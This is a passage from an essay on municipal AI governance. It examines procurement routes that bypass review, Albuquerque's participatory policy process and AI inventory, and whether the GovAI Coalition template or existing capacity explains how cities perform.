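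Seattle's revised AI policy is a sign of capacity. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city updated its rules in 2025 after nearly 40 pilot programmes, adding staff training and a method for evaluating AI tools. Those additions seem to draw on the pilots. The new policy also bans emotion analysis, social scoring and links to weapons systems. The pilots seem unlikely to have prompted these bans, which more likely came from other texts. All three are in the GovAI Coalition's template, and Seattle is a member.

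### How AI tools get around the purchasing office

The template relies on purchasing to control vendors, but many AI tools never reach the purchasing office. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology departments, and each explained how their city would buy an AI system.

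In a full purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals, a committee scores the bids, and lawyers negotiate a contract. The template's vendor clauses fit this process well because staff can put the FactSheet's questions in the request and the coalition's terms in the contract. Most of the cities picked the items in these documents that mattered most to them, as San José, Sacramento and Santa Cruz did with the policy template.

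Other routes skip some or all of these steps:

- **Small purchases.** Below a certain price, an employee can buy a tool with a government card. Free tools cost nothing, so they never reach the threshold.
- **Piggyback contracts.** A city joins a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
- **Donations.** A company, foundation or university gives the city a system.
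- **Updates.** A vendor adds AI to software that the city already uses. Six of the 19 interviewees had struggled to switch off such features.

Cities usually accept terms that somebody else wrote when they make small purchases or use piggyback contracts. A policy can require a FactSheet from every vendor, but an employee who opens a free chatbot account has no vendor representative to ask for one. Cities set price thresholds on the assumption that expensive purchases are riskier. That works fairly well for office furniture, but a free transcription tool can send the contents of a confidential meeting to an outside company.

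Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI through these other routes. They judged this from interviews and did not count purchases. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of under 200,000, so the study may not describe small towns well. It also took place in the GovAI Coalition's first months, before most cities had time to use its documents.

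Even in a full purchase, the clauses may fail. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to complete a FactSheet or answer questions about their systems. Some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. When vendors did answer, staff could not always interpret the answers. One privacy specialist's city asked for a standard measure of a model's accuracy but had nobody who could tell whether the number was good.

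The study also has the best evidence that a written rule can give an employee more power. One city's policy made AI review a condition of purchase. When a vendor told the city's technology director that basic performance figures were "proprietary", an answer the policy did not allow, she refused to buy the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead after vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. A template that creates a review without letting the reviewer block a purchase leaves out the power this director used.

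Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews separate from formal purchasing, so those reviews can cover free tools. A city could also require approval before anyone uses an AI tool for city work, whatever the tool costs and however it was obtained. San José's policy applies to "using" AI as well as buying it, but under its handbook a purchase request or a product update triggers a review, and an employee's free account might involve neither. Reviewing every tool for every employee would take far too long, so a shared list like Sonoma's seems the most practical option for a small government.

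Johnson and colleagues helped spread AI governance through their interviews. They shared educational material with the cities afterwards, and report that the conversations often led cities to join networks such as the GovAI Coalition, change how they buy AI, or even write a policy.

### Who took part in Albuquerque

Albuquerque, New Mexico, chose a slower process than filling in a template. The City Council's 2024 resolution, *Directing the City Administration to Create an Artificial Intelligence Policy Working Group*, called for staff from 11 city offices to work with unions, civil rights advocates, software vendors, academics and residents. It set aside $50,000 and requested a report within nine months. The report had to include an inventory of the city's AI, a cost analysis and an enforcement plan.

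The resulting document, the City of Albuquerque's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), names three unions, two civil rights advocates and two software vendors among the "invited" members of the working group. The word leaves open who attended and whose advice the city took. City of Albuquerque's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) announced a one-hour online hearing on the draft, with two minutes for each speaker. (The policy itself says it "is not an act of rule-making".)

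Albuquerque's process still involved much more participation than a template requires. *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, 2026) finds that local AI governance in Canada relies on outside companies' systems and lacks civic participation, so Albuquerque's process would be unusual there too.

The inventory discloses more than San Diego County's. It lists the police department's facial recognition tool, Clearview AI, along with software that extracts data from phones and a system that tracks officers' conduct. The costs it lists also support the procurement study. The cost of chatbots and other writing tools is given as "None", and the police systems have no cost "for AI components", which suggests that AI came as part of products the department already had. A purchasing rule that applies only above a certain price would not cover any of these tools.

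But the inventory leaves out much of what the council requested. The council asked in its resolution for the risks and negative effects of each use, but the inventory has columns only for benefits and costs. It lists the benefit of Clearview AI as "Faster intelligence gathering" and doesn't mention mistaken matches. The council had also asked for a cost analysis, but there is no separate section for it, and the policy says the technology department will analyse costs later.

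Albuquerque drafted its policy locally but borrowed from San José. It ranks AI systems by the severity of harm and people's ability to opt out, the two main factors in San José's handbook. It also calls for an AI Review, a FactSheet and a Data Usage Protocol, all of which San José uses. Albuquerque added a third factor, public impact, which gives more points to systems with broad public benefits. As a result, its example, a multilingual chatbot for the city's information line, scores 7 out of 9 and needs the fullest level of review. A small technology department could easily spend its time reviewing popular, fairly safe tools.

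The working group's most ambitious idea was an Emerging Technologies Board that would review major purchases, hear complaints and enforce the policy. The policy gives most of this work to the technology department instead, but the idea survived. The City of Albuquerque's *Finance & Government Operations Committee Agenda* (2026) for August 10, 2026 lists one bill to create an AI ordinance and another to create an Emerging Technology Advisory Board. Their sponsors are Tammy Fiebelkorn and Dan Champine, the councillors behind the 2024 resolution.

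The process produced an inventory, and two councillors were still pursuing the subject two years later. It had not yet produced the board, and the word "Advisory" suggests that the new version might have less power than the working group wanted. The inventory probably resulted more from the council's order than from who took part, since the resolution would have required one even if city staff had worked alone. A city that adopted the GovAI template could pass the same order.

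### Template, size or money

The governments with the best records also had advantages that a template could not provide. San José already had a privacy office and a habit of reviewing technology. Johnson and colleagues found that other cities with privacy programmes also often gave AI work to their privacy staff and adapted existing procedures. If such cities are also more likely to join the GovAI Coalition, observers may credit the template with capacity that came from the older privacy programme.

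Size matters too, though larger governments don't always do better. In the procurement study, employees of smaller cities were less likely to know about existing resources and felt overwhelmed. Yet New York City, the largest in the country, still lacked a complete inventory in 2026, three years after its first audit. A large government has more staff to do reviews, but also more departments that buy their own software and prefer not to seek approval. A town with one IT manager might find its tools easier to list but much harder to evaluate.

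A law can also lead a government to compile an inventory without a template. San Francisco is compiling one because its AI transparency ordinance requires it, according to the city's *Responsible Use of AI in City Government*, which links to a preliminary list.

San Diego County comes closest to showing that adopting a policy has an effect, because most of the systems it lists date from after it adopted one. But the county was probably also buying more AI in those months, and its supervisors had been working on the subject since 2024. Anderson (2025) presented a governance structure to the board in *Establishing a County Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Framework and Governance Structure*, five months before the board adopted the policy. The same political interest could have produced both the policy and the list.

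If a template does help, research on workplace discrimination suggests that the clause naming an officer may be the most valuable part. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private employers over three decades. Making particular people or committees responsible for diversity led to the broadest gains for women and minorities in management, and training worked better in companies that had done so. Those employers were not local governments, and AI reviews are a different task, but the finding suggests that Santa Cruz's decision to give the work to an IT manager could matter more than which of the template's principles it kept.

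A researcher could isolate the template's effect by pairing governments of similar size and budget that had no privacy programme, one that adopted the template and one that wrote its own policy. Two years later, the researcher would ask both governments for records of the officer's working hours, the last ten reviews, the signed contracts for the three largest AI purchases, and any system the government had refused. The pairs should include towns with no IT department, since none of the governments with good records here is that small.
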